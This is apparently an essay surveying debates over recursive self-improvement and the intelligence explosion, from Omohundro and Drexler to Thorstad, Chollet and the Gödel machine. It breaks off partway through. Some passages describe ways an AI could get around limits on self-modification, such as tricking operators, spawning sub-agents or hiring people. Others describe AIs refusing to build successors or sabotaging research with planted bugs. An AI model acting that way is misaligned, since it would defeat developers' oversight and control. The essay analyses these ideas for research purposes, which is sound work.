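The LessWrong wiki entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes Yudkowsky's related argument that a self-improving AI "should either flatline or blow up", because a gradual rise would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. This applies as much to an AI that builds successors as to one that rewrites itself, and it assumes that nothing outside the loop determines the speed of improvement. If every generation has to wait for new chips, for example, progress could be fairly steady across a wide range of returns.

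### Improving a system that can't edit itself

If an explosion required self-rewriting, developers could prevent one by blocking each AI's access to its own code. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that this would probably fail. A system with goals can usually pursue them better by becoming more capable, so it has a reason to get around the restriction. It might alter the software that runs it, or persuade or trick a human operator into doing so.

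Omohundro then imagined designers trying to solve the problem from the inside, by giving the system a "revulsion" towards changing its own machine code. The system would still benefit from being more capable, so it would look for improvements that the revulsion didn't cover. It could:

- build separate systems that are improved versions of itself;
- put new algorithms into outside "assistants" and call on them when it needs them;
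- hire somebody else to do the work;
- add an interpreted layer, meaning a fixed program that follows instructions the system can freely rewrite.

The interpreted layer is the least obvious of these, but it is now familiar. A language model with fixed weights can rewrite the instructions and tools in its scaffold, and the combined system may then do things it couldn't do before. Whether this counts as "self-modification" depends on whether the scaffold is part of the system, but the weights stay the same either way.

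Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, made a similar point in "Self-improvement without self-modification", a short LessWrong post from July 2015. He argued that an AI doesn't need access to its entire code to improve, because it can create sub-agents (separate agents that act on its behalf) or change only part of itself. For instance, a system might be able to replace the module that searches its memory but not alter its goals or its main reasoning program. In the discussion of "The subagent problem is really hard", from September 2015, Armstrong accepted that developers could deny an AI access to its source code, but pointed out that a world able to build one would contain plenty of other tools for building AIs.

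These arguments show that a lack of write access wouldn't be enough to stop a capable and determined system, but not that the alternatives work as well as editing. A sub-agent is an improvement only if the AI knows how to make an agent better than itself. To block Omohundro's routes, developers would have to restrict the system's money, computing power and contact with people, as well as its access to its own code.

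Omohundro also assumes that the system would want to improve. Salib thinks the danger from improved versions would deter many AIs from improving themselves, but accepts that people might create dangerous superintelligent AIs "without any help from AIs themselves". Their reluctance would therefore not rule out superintelligence.

In *AI self-improvement is possible*, bhauth (2023) doubts that AIs would always be so cautious. People knowingly do things that are likely to change their values, such as going to college or having a child. And if no agent would ever produce a more intelligent successor with different goals, people would never create superhuman AI that doesn't share theirs. The comparison with people refutes the claim that an intelligent agent would never take the risk, but it gives little evidence of how often AIs would take it.

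### Research spread over many services

Omohundro and Armstrong still imagine one agent that wants to improve and finds a way. In 2019, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, described a process without such an agent at its centre. He suggested viewing AI systems as products of research and development that provide services by performing tasks. AI research also consists of tasks, and as developers automate more of them, AI technology speeds up its own development. Drexler thought this could lead to recursive improvement across "distributed systems", which he contrasted sharply with self-improvement inside a single, opaque agent.

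For example, a company might use one service to suggest changes to a network's structure, another to write the training code, a third to prepare the data and a fourth to test the results. If the tests go well, the company uses the new network to provide better versions of all four services. The service that writes code only has to write good code. It doesn't need to read its own weights, or to know or care that it will be replaced.

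Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) describes company data suggesting that the strongest models have sped up coding, debugging and research.

A defender of the self-rewriting requirement could answer that the company as a whole is the system that rewrites itself. In a sense this is true, because the company's people and programs can read, change and replace its software. But this makes the requirement very weak, because any cycle of improvement would satisfy it if we drew the boundary widely enough. For example, a car factory that uses its own trucks to deliver parts for better trucks would be "modifying itself". The claim that one AI must be able to read and rewrite its own code would still be false.

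Drexler's picture makes it easier to separate authority from technical ability. People could keep the right to decide which new versions go into use, even if automated services did all the research. Their decisions would lengthen each round, perhaps by hours or weeks, but capability could still rise explosively if the gains from each round were large enough.

### Can a neural network edit itself?

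Most early writing on seed AI described a hypothetical program that its designers understood. The entry on recursive self-improvement says that systems not designed for the purpose, such as neural networks, "would have a harder time self-improving". After neural networks became the leading approach to AI, some people concluded that the case for an intelligence explosion had weakened.

DragonGod, a pseudonymous contributor to LessWrong, argued in April 2023 that a neural network inspecting itself would struggle to find the kind of flaw that a programmer finds in source code. Networks aren't divided into modules with clear functions, as well-written programs are. The largest ones also cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train. DragonGod allowed that an advanced network might one day analyze how its own mind works, but expected AI to be dangerous or to have transformed the world well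 before then.

DragonGod accepted that AI could help improve AI, probably by models training more capable successors. But each round would take so much money and computing power that DragonGod thought this process much less likely to be "prompt critical", in Yudkowsky's term. On this account, going from roughly human ability to far beyond it would take years, possibly decades.

Some of those who replied to DragonGod thought that a model's source code is its training code, and that its weights are more like a compiled program. Programmers seldom edit the machine instructions that a compiler produces. They change the source code and run the compiler again. Similarly, a model that is good at programming could improve the training code without understanding any of the weights.

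The analogy holds for human work, since people already improve neural networks this way. But training takes far longer than running a compiler and usually produces a successor, so the reply supports the feedback loop but not self-rewriting.

Other commenters defended direct editing. One suggested that because AI systems had learned to predict how proteins fold, they might also learn to predict the effects of changing particular weights. DragonGod doubted that a system could work out useful changes without doing roughly the same computation as training. Another commenter thought direct editing might be possible but not worthwhile, because further training or suitable tools would probably achieve the same result with less computing power. None of them had experimental evidence. The argument about computing power seems the strongest, because even a model that could edit its weights would gain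 little by doing so if training worked better.

Another proposal involved no editing. A model would design new AI systems, and automatically graded tasks would test them. One task would be to design a better AI, so the best systems would take over the design work. The commenter who suggested this estimated that each design tested would cost more than $2 million and thought that finding a good one might take several thousand attempts. At $2 million each, three thousand attempts would cost $6 billion. The commenter expected the method to work, but cited its cost as a reason an explosion couldn't happen very suddenly.

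The dispute therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion in which AIs build their successors, but it makes a very fast explosion harder to defend. Anyone who expects a neural network to become superintelligent over a weekend has to explain either how it would improve without a new training run or how the run could be so short.

### Dangerous before it improves itself

By 2022, critics were asking why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had spent so much time on recursive self-improvement. In June that year, two of its staff, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, replied in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* that the important conclusion had always been that a sufficiently intelligent AI would rapidly improve until it left humans far behind, not that people should expect a seed AI. They say that around 2008 many people thought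 AI was impossible or could never get far beyond humans, and that recursive self-improvement was a simple argument against both views.

Yudkowsky's best guess was once that an intelligence explosion would begin with a seed AI. Neural networks didn't work well in the early 2000s, so it was reasonable to think that researchers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Researchers who understood it could then write a small, clean program and leave the rest of the work to that program. Instead, people found ways to produce a lot of intelligence without understanding much about it.

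A later reviewer of the post disputes this history, pointing out that MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had intended to build a seed AI itself, so self-improvement was a plan as well as an argument. The reviewer seems to be right about the plan, which helps explain why the image of a self-rewriting program has lasted but doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

Soares and Bensinger's most important concession here is that people might "fumble their way" to an AI with extraordinary abilities before it does much self-improvement. If its mind is complicated and messy, it might work out how to build dangerous nanotechnology before it works out how to improve itself. They still think self-improvement has a decent chance of playing an important part early on.

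People who argue that self-rewriting isn't required cite AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for Go and other board games, as evidence that AI can surpass humans without it. AlphaZero became superhuman by playing against itself, which changed its weights but not its learning algorithm. This shows that a fixed learning procedure can take a system from beginner to far above the best humans in one field. It wasn't an intelligence explosion, because AlphaZero didn't get any better at designing AI.

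### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI with human feedback, objected to a different part of the defence. He agreed that AI would improve AI, but he saw "making AI better" as one human activity among many, and saw no reason why machines should become superhuman at it much earlier than at everything else. He guessed that machines would surpass people at 15 to 60 percent of tasks before surpassing them at AI research, though he called the range made up.

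He expected AI systems to take over parts of the research while people still did the rest. Progress would speed up over years rather than decades, and companies could share or copy one another's improvements much as they do now. He predicted that by the time AI had doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would already earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other work, and probably about a trillion.

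Christiano contrasted this with the idea of a single threshold, which he found in Yudkowsky's writing. On that view, an early AI can improve only some parts of its own design and soon runs out of gains. Then one innovation raises k above 1, and the AI improves rapidly without human help. Christiano thought k would pass 1 long before anything dramatic happened, while progress was still slow by human standards. Growth would then accelerate gradually, and people could forecast it from existing trends.

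Christiano also questioned an old reason for expecting AI to be especially good at improving itself. Yudkowsky had suggested that people are bad at programming because the brain has no part devoted to code, and that an AI could be given a sort of "codic cortex". Christiano pointed out that by 2022, the systems that wrote code were learning to do it with much the same styles and tools as human programmers. This suggests that AI would improve AI through ordinary research and engineering, without special insight into its own mind.

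Soares replied that his expectation of sudden changes didn't rest on recursive self-improvement. Human ancestors seem to have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees didn't, after which people developed every science within a few centuries. AI might cross a similar threshold. His median guess was that some self-modification would probably be "part of the mix". He admitted that he or Yudkowsky had perhaps failed to distinguish the threshold for self-improvement from other thresholds.

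That admission removes much of the reason to treat self-rewriting as a requirement. Soares and Christiano still disagree about whether the rise will be sudden, but neither of their accounts requires an AI to rewrite its own code.

### What each argument needs

An AI that builds a successor may need to read and change the successor's code, and someone must have the authority to deploy the successor. The table covers only what each author's argument requires of an AI regarding its own code or weights.

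| Argument | Read | Understand | Write | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosemore and Goertzel: an AGI joins a research laboratory | Its design, as they state it | Yes, about as well as a human designer | No | No |
| Yudkowsky: one AI quickly rewrites its software | Yes | Enough to find changes that work | Yes | Yes, since waiting for approval would slow it |
| Yudkowsky: minimal conditions | No | No, if it can build something better | No | No |
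| Hanson: many systems trade improvements | No | No | No | No |
| Omohundro: a locked-out system builds others | No | Enough to design an improved version | No | No |
| Armstrong: sub-agents | No | No | No | No |
| Armstrong: partial changes | In part | In part | In part | Over that part |
| Drexler: automated research services | No | No | No | No |
| DragonGod: a network edits itself, which he doubts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
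| DragonGod: a network trains a successor | No | No | No | No |
| Soares and Bensinger: AI becomes dangerous first | No | No | No | No |
| Christiano: AI gradually takes over AI research | No | No | No | No |

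## Where critics say the argument breaks

Many critics accept that machines may one day match people, and some expect machines to surpass them, but they doubt that each improvement would lead to another of similar size. In Chalmers's terms, they mostly reject premise 3, the step from AI+ to AI++. A few also doubt premise 2, and Salib argues that AIs able to keep improving themselves would choose not to. Most of these critics have a self-improving machine in mind, which leaves open whether their objections also apply to a machine that builds a successor.

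### Growth that has to last

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and asks how fast it would have to grow. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would take 20 years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), considers a faster pattern called hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. In one of his models, intelligence increases a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

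Rapid growth often slows down. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026, but it was a little over 8 billion when that year began.

Thorstad therefore thinks that anyone who predicts such growth needs unusually strong evidence. This seems right about Bostrom, who thinks the rise to superintelligence would very likely take between minutes and a few years. It is a weaker objection to Chalmers, who allows decades. Doubling every two years would be fast enough for him, and the number of transistors on the best chips grew at roughly that rate from 1972 to 2022, from 3,500 to 114 billion.

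But Thorstad gives several reasons to expect intelligence to grow more slowly than transistor counts. One is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Chip researchers also became far less productive, and the industry kept up its pace only by spending much more on research. Thorstad thinks replacing human researchers with AIs wouldn't solve this, because the remaining problems would still be harder.

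The best reply is that AIs could greatly increase the amount of research. If a company can copy its best researcher a million times, progress might accelerate even though each discovery takes more work. That depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of making discoveries. Yudkowsky also treats the returns on reinvested intelligence as the key issue. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already assume that research becomes less productive.

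Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt, because speeding up one part of a process doesn't speed up the rest. If developing a new model takes nine months of research and one month of training, infinitely fast researchers would still need a month for each model, so development could become at most ten times faster. Improving the chips would take longer, because someone has to mine materials, build factories and supply energy. Chip designers also face physical limits, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These constraints affect an AI that builds successors at least as much as one that rewrites itself, and probably more, because a program can edit its scaffold without waiting for a training run or a factory.

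Thorstad also argues that increases in computing power yield smaller and smaller gains in intelligence. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil. The chess and Go results depend on the scale used. Both games use Elo ratings, and each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. That isn't enough to defend the proportionality thesis, though, because nobody has shown that either scale tracks the ability to design AI.

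When Thorstad wrote, many forecasters expected the long improvement in chips to end within the decade, and others thought it already had. AI chips have kept improving, but Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on them has grown faster. Rising spending can sustain progress even as productivity falls, so the continued improvement doesn't refute him.

### What Chalmers and Bostrom offer in support

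Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis with an example. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, but that it let Turing design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the returns would stay high through dozens of generations. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but still couldn't have designed a computer.

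Both points are good. The second weakens Chalmers's argument less, because one version of it replaces intelligence with a specific ability such as programming. But the example doesn't fit that version well either, because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, and the gap between Turing and an average person may not have been small.

Chalmers answered a similar worry in 2012, when the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method of improving AI can be extended forever. Chalmers agreed that one method probably wouldn't lead all the way to AI++, but he expected more intelligent systems to find new methods and so get past the local optimum where an ordinary search would stop. He admitted he had no knockdown argument. He also thought the prospects for a singularity might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was disappointed that none of the commentators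 had focused on it.

Chalmers argued that even if human thinking is close to the best possible, a machine might do in one second what hundreds of scientists did in five years on the Manhattan Project. He thought such a machine would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs. This speedup needs only faster hardware and more copies, not an AI that rewrites its own code.

Chalmers also passed on a parody from a teacher who heard him speak at Berkeley. In it, a superteacher is one who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. Teachers produce successors without rewriting their own brains, and the gains still run out. Chalmers suggests that the limits of the human brain may be the reason. The comparison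 isn't exact, because an AI's successor can have a bigger network and more computing power than its designer, but it shows that building successors doesn't guarantee an explosion.

Bostrom's case rests on a model in which the growth rate of intelligence equals design effort divided by recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. He gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Thorstad finds some of them plausible but too weak. For instance, an AI could learn from a whole library, but humanity already has those books, and they have helped us only to a limited extent. Thorstad considers other suggestions possible, such as a single insight that produces superintelligence, but says Bostrom gives no evidence for them.

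Bostrom also assumes that a system's capacity has been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that improvement gets easier as systems get better. Thorstad objects that hardware doubled at about that rate but intelligence didn't, and that the research effort behind the hardware rose enormously. This is his most effective criticism, because without that assumption Bostrom's model no longer produces hyperbolic growth.

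### Improving the algorithm alone

Resistance could also increase as a system becomes more intelligent. Benthall (2015) says in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that Bostrom doesn't mention this possibility. Suppose a system at level 10 gains one point a month. At level 20, it has twice the designing power, but each point is twice as hard to gain. It still gains one point a month, so there is no explosion.

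To find out whether resistance really would be high, Benthall looks at prediction, which he considers part of any kind of intelligence. He models a predicting machine with Bayes' rule, a formula for changing beliefs in response to evidence:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

H is a hypothesis, such as "it will rain tomorrow", and D is the data, such as today's air pressure. P(H) is the prior, the probability the machine assigns to the hypothesis before it receives the data. P(H|D) is the probability it should assign afterwards. P(D|H) is how likely the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(D) is how likely the data are overall.

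The machine could improve in four ways:

- **Accuracy.** It could do the calculation more exactly, but it can't do better than a perfect calculation.
- **Speed.** It could find a faster algorithm, but its hardware sets a maximum speed.
- **Prior.** It could start with better beliefs. But the prior is by definition what the machine hasn't learned from data, so it has no intelligent way to choose a better one.
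- **Data.** It could collect more informative data. This has no fixed limit, but the machine has to interact with the world to do it.

Benthall concludes that a machine can't set off an explosion by changing its algorithms alone, and would need faster hardware and better data. He calls this "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion in general.

The weakness is that the limit, even if real, may be far away. An exact Bayesian calculation would take far too long for most realistic problems, so programs use approximations that leave a lot of room for improvement. Genewein and colleagues estimate rapid gains in algorithmic efficiency, which don't suggest that resistance to further improvement is already prohibitive.

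The argument is also much weaker if the machine builds a successor. The successor can run on new chips and learn from new data. Its designer can even give it, in effect, a better prior by choosing a network structure that worked well in earlier systems. Benthall can still argue that growth would slow if chips and data became harder to get, as with the shortage of human text that Genewein and colleagues expect.

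### Does intelligence sit inside one machine?

In November 2017, the AI researcher François Chollet published an essay now titled "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" on his website. Yudkowsky replied nine days later in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which quotes much of the essay.

Chollet argued that intelligence belongs to a whole system of brain, body, environment and culture. Children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human abilities, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. People with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. He concluded that nobody can make an agent arbitrarily intelligent by improving only its brain, just as speeding up a conveyor belt doesn't by itself make a factory produce more.

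François Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered that this average includes worlds without any patterns, unlike ours. Suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads four times in a row. A simple rule from probability theory gives a 5/6 chance of heads on the next toss. The rule would be useless in a world where every sequence of tosses was equally likely, but it works well for real coins. A person can also spot patterns that the rule misses, such as a repeating head-tail-tail sequence. So some problem-solvers are more general than others in our world, and the theorem doesn't rule out a machine that is more general than a person.

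Yudkowsky's most effective reply to the remaining objections was to ask why the same reasoning doesn't rule out humans. Humans and chimpanzees both depend on their bodies and surroundings, yet humans can do far more. Chalmers had already given a more direct answer to commentators who stressed embodiment and culture. He argued that if intelligence needs a body and a society, developers can provide them, for example by putting the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems. Language models already get a good deal of human culture from their training text.

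Chollet also argued that civilization as a whole will create superhuman AI, over a long period and with the help of books, computers and science. No individual could do it, he wrote, and no single AI will be able to build one greater than itself. Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself in three days to play Go better than people had learned to in all their time studying the game. This shows that one system can sometimes outdo a civilization's work on a problem. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can play millions of games quickly. An AI researcher has to train models to find out whether an idea works, so Go is a weak guide to how fast one machine could do AI research.

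Chollet thought that better tools have long helped people make better tools, but that progress has stayed roughly linear because bottlenecks appear elsewhere. In the AI Podcast interview clip *François Chollet*, he accepted that recursive self-improvement is real and that problem-solving can speed up, but denied that this usually leads to an explosion. Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has grown exponentially, but broadly agreed that science hadn't sped up in recent decades and blamed human institutions for this. Their dispute, like Thorstad's, is now mainly about growth.

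Much of the disagreement about single machines goes away if the argument relies on AIs building successors instead of rewriting themselves. Chollet himself expected civilization to use AIs to build better AIs. Yudkowsky said in the MIRI reply that it matters little whether we count a system as one agent or a hundred. He also treated recursive self-improvement as only one part of a broader question about how ability grows with resources and further work.

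Some of what Chollet wrote about AI systems is out of date. In 2017, he described them as extremely specialised, citing systems that played Go or classified images, but a single language model can now write software, prove theorems and discuss history. Chollet also designed ARC-AGI-1, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar problems. He called failure on it a sign of "near-total inability to adapt" in a comment quoted on Simon Willison's blog, and models have since passed it. None of this tests his claim that a lone AI couldn't build a better one, because AI companies still supply the people, chips and data.

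### The compiler that compiles itself

The science fiction author Ted Chiang compared a self-improving AI to a compiler in his New Yorker essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". Olsen writes in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that the essay is about the idea that programs could endlessly design better versions of themselves.

Compilers do compile themselves. Suppose a programmer writes the source code for a new compiler that produces fast programs. She has only an old compiler, which produces slow ones, so she uses it to translate the new source code. The result is a compiler that runs slowly but produces fast programs. It takes, say, 60 seconds to translate a large program.

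She now gives this compiler its own source code, and it produces a second version that does the same job in 40 seconds. If she then compiles the same source code with the second version, she gets a third that also takes 40 seconds. The third is normally identical to the second because both came from the same source code by the same rules. Some compiler developers check for this, since a difference suggests a bug.

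The compiler gained speed once because it applied its rules to its own code, as it would to any other program. It gained no new rules, so somebody has to think of a better way to translate code and write it into the source before the compiler can improve further.

Yudkowsky accepts that compilers don't set off runaway improvement, so the dispute is about whether an AI would be like a compiler. The comparison is a good objection to the view that applying a program to itself is enough to cause runaway improvement. It is a weaker objection if the AI can do the programmer's work, and coding models can already suggest new algorithms, which no ordinary compiler does. These models may still run out of useful ideas, but that would be because good ideas are hard to find.

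The same problem arises if AIs build successors instead of rewriting themselves. The second compiler is already a successor, because the first remains on the disk unchanged. A series of AIs would stall in the same way if each one only reproduced its designer's methods more efficiently.

### The human level and shrinking gains

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) expected machines to surpass people in 30 or 40 years but thought a runaway rise in their intelligence was improbable. Yampolskiy (2017) answered Walsh's arguments one by one in *The Singularity May Be Near*, although he had made similar arguments himself.

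Walsh points out that thinking faster isn't the same as being more intelligent, since a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. Yampolskiy suggests that a dog might learn to play decently with thousands of years of training, but admits that this is speculation. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives a better reply, that an AI could also have more powerful ways of representing problems. The dog comparison also doesn't fit a system that can already do AI research, because speeding it up would produce more AI research.

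Walsh also asks why the human level should be a tipping point. Intelligence runs along a spectrum from cockroaches to mice to people, and people differ from one another, so it isn't clear whose level a machine would have to pass. Some writers answer that humans are special because only we can design new intelligence. Walsh thinks this assumes what they need to prove, that we are intelligent enough to build a machine that could start an intelligence explosion.

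Yampolskiy bases his reply on the Church-Turing thesis. Under this thesis, a person with unlimited time and paper could compute exactly the same functions as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Human intelligence would then be equivalent to a universal computer, a special kind of machine. This isn't convincing, because an old home computer with enough extra memory is also universal in this sense, and it can't design anything. Chalmers argued in 2012, in answer to a different argument about computability, that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same computational class, so we can learn little about their intelligence from that class.

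Many learning programs have improved for a while and then stopped. J. S. Hall asks whether there is some level of ability at which a program could improve without limit. Nobody has shown that there is. The human level could still matter because human researchers currently design AI, and a machine as good as they are could join them, whether or not there is anything special about human minds.

Walsh argues that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it, and he considers this one of his strongest arguments. A system that learns to recognise speech doesn't also learn to improve its learning algorithm. He quotes Chalmers as saying that if we produce AI by machine learning, "we will be able to improve the learning algorithm" soon afterwards. Walsh objects that the system might not be able to improve it. But Chalmers's "we" means the people who built the system, so the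 objection doesn't address his claim.

Walsh's objection has more force against premise 3, where machines do the designing. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligent system would by definition be better than people at AI research, and so could improve "its successor". He still thinks this is probably Walsh's strongest objection, because further improvement may be impossible. His reply supports successor-building, which requires a machine to be good at AI research but not to have any special ability to improve itself.

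Walsh argues that with diminishing returns, improvement can continue forever and still have a ceiling, as in Chalmers's example of halving gains. Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + .... This is true, but the series grows extremely slowly. It takes 83 terms to pass 5 and 12,367 to pass 10. At one generation a day, reaching 10 would take almost 34 years, and reaching 100 would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. Shrinking gains therefore needn't impose a ceiling, but an explosion also has to be fast. The same arithmetic applies if an AI builds successors instead of rewriting its own code.

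Walsh adds that physics and mathematics limit what any machine can do. For example, some problems have no general solution, however powerful the computer. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligent machine wouldn't need to solve those problems, and that the other limits may be far above the human level, though neither he nor Walsh can say where those limits are.

Walsh wrote that deep learning algorithms "have not improved themselves" and that people had made all the improvements. That observation is now out of date, because the Anthropic data that Axios described suggest that models speed up AI research. But these models help people develop better systems, which is closer to building successors than to an algorithm improving itself.

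### Would an AI want a better version?

Salib argues that most AIs capable of improving AI would have good reasons not to, because a more capable system might not share their goals.

He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a stronger AI with the same goal. If each counts only the clips it makes itself, the first has created a more capable competitor for metal. Sharing a single goal might not help, because an AI can learn a different goal from the one its developers reward. In one experiment, developers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys. A paper clip AI might similarly come to value bending metal, and its successor might value casting it.

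Salib thinks AIs will learn to recognise this danger before they learn to improve themselves, and that making an improved AI share their goals will be harder still. He therefore predicts that progress will plateau for a time around the human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

The argument applies at least as well to an AI that builds a successor as to one that rewrites itself. Salib thinks both carry the risk, but the risk is easier to see with a successor, because the original AI still exists and may lose its resources or be destroyed.

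An AI that secretly rewrites itself needs a reason to do so, but a model that writes training code at an engineer's request doesn't need to want a successor, because the engineer has made the decision. Salib himself exempts AI tools that have no awareness of their own goals. He suggests that AIs might cooperate to sabotage human research, for example by adding bugs to code, but this would require enough of them to refuse to help without being replaced by more cooperative models. Chalmers counts such a refusal as a defeater, so his premises still hold even if Salib is right.

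Progress hasn't levelled off so far. When Salib wrote in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 could explain the risk that more capable AIs pose to other AIs, but it wasn't very good at machine learning research. Newer models are much better at this research, and companies use them for it. This shows that a model can describe the danger and still help build the next model. It doesn't refute Salib's prediction, which is about AIs that match people at every mental task and have some say in whether more capable AIs are built.

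### Replacing self-rewriting with successors

| Objection | Does it still hold if machines build successors? |
|---|---|
| Thorstad: good ideas become harder to find | Yes, equally |
| Thorstad: bottlenecks and physical limits | Yes, and more strongly where each successor needs a training run or new chips |
| Benthall: changing algorithms alone isn't enough | Mostly not, since a successor can have new hardware, data and design |
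| Chollet: no single mind can build a greater one | Only against a machine working alone |
| Chollet: feedback loops meet bottlenecks | Yes, equally |
| Chiang: a recompiled compiler gains only once | Yes, if the successors bring no new ideas |
| Walsh: the human level may not be a tipping point | Yes, but matching human AI researchers could still matter |
| Walsh: skill at a task isn't skill at improving | Less so, since the designer needs only to be good at AI research |
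| Walsh: gains may shrink or reach a limit | Yes, equally |
| Salib: an AI would avoid creating a rival | Yes, if the AI has its own goals and can refuse |

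## Mathematical results on programs that read and change themselves

Thorstad, Chollet and the other critics argue mostly from the history of technology, which can't settle what a new kind of machine could do. Logicians have proved theorems about a simpler case, a program that works on the text of programs, including its own. Such a program can obtain its own code quite easily, but determining whether a change to that code is an improvement is much harder.

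### A program that prints itself

It seems impossible for a program to contain its own full text, because the copy inside it would need another copy inside that, and so on forever. Yet programmers can write a program that prints its own text exactly without opening any file. They call it a quine. Here is one in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The first half of the line stores a template under the name s. The second half fills the gap marked %r with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. (Python turns the doubled percent sign into a single one.) The output is the same as the original line. The program avoids the regress by using the template twice, once as the text with the gap and once as the text that fills it. An English instruction can do the same: Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: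 "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

The logician Stephen Kleene, to whom *Machine Self-Reference* traces the study of such programs, showed in 1938 that printing is only one example. His second recursion theorem concerns any procedure f that takes the text of a program and always returns the text of a program. For every such f there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does:

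φₑ ≃ φ_f(e)

Here φₑ is what the program e computes, and ≃ means that the two programs give the same output for every input. If f turns a text x into a program that prints x, then e prints e, so e is a quine. If f turns x into a program that counts the characters in x, then e prints its own length. A programmer can therefore write "take my own source code and do this to it", and some program will do it.

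To prove this, let d(u) be the program that runs u on u's own text, then runs the result as a program. Let v be a program that turns any text u into f(d(u)), and let e = d(v). By the definition of d, e runs v on v's own text, gets f(d(v)), which is f(e), and runs it.

So a program can easily read its own code, but predicting what the code will do is harder. Yampolskiy worries that a system would need all its memory to model itself and would have no room left for the result. Kleene's theorem doesn't remove that problem. It does yield a program that simulates its own first million steps, but the simulation takes more than a million steps, so the program generally can't find out what it will do any sooner than by doing it. Copying a neural network's file of weights takes minutes but doesn't show which weights to change.

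### Von Neumann's threshold

In the late 1940s, John von Neumann was puzzled that machines seemed able to make only things simpler than themselves, while living things have had more complex descendants. He imagined an automaton floating among spare parts that it could pick up and assemble. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes his design, which has a constructor that can build any machine from a blueprint, a copier that duplicates blueprints without interpreting them, a controller, and a blueprint of these three parts.

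The controller has the copier make two copies of the blueprint. The constructor uses up one copy in building a new constructor, copier and controller. The controller then attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it. As in the quine, the same text, here the blueprint, serves both as instructions and as something to copy.

If an extra part is added to both the machine and its blueprint, the offspring will inherit it. Later generations will also inherit random changes to the description of that part, some of which will be useful. A change to the constructor, copier or controller is more likely to leave the offspring unable to reproduce.

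Von Neumann concluded that automata below a "critical size" make simpler automata, but that above this size the process can become "explosive" if properly arranged, with each automaton producing more complex ones. This result is about successors, because the parent builds a separate machine and does not change itself.

Von Neumann's design shows that a machine can make something as complex as itself. But he never defined complexity precisely (he called it "the potentiality to do things") or said how large the critical size is. His constructor will build a more complex machine if it has the blueprint for one, but the blueprint has to come from somebody or from a long series of lucky accidents. Thorstad's objection that good ideas become harder to find is about producing the blueprint, which the design doesn't address.

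### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. He named it after Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning program, and a utility function, which defines what counts as success. A typical choice is the total reward the machine can expect from the present time t until the end of its life at time T:

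u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

It also has a list of axioms describing its hardware, the cost of each operation, whatever its designers know about the environment, and its own initial software. Schmidhuber sees "no fundamental problem" in including that last item, since a program can print itself. Finally, it has a proof searcher. The machine then works as follows:

1. The problem solver deals with the outside world and collects rewards, while the proof searcher gets a share of the computing time.
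2. The searcher tries out many small programs. Each can propose a rewrite and write out a proof about it, line by line, from the axioms.
3. The searcher checks whether a proof ends in the required theorem, that switching to the rewrite at a stated moment has higher utility than carrying on with the present software.
4. If it does, and the moment hasn't passed, the machine waits for it and hands control to the rewrite.
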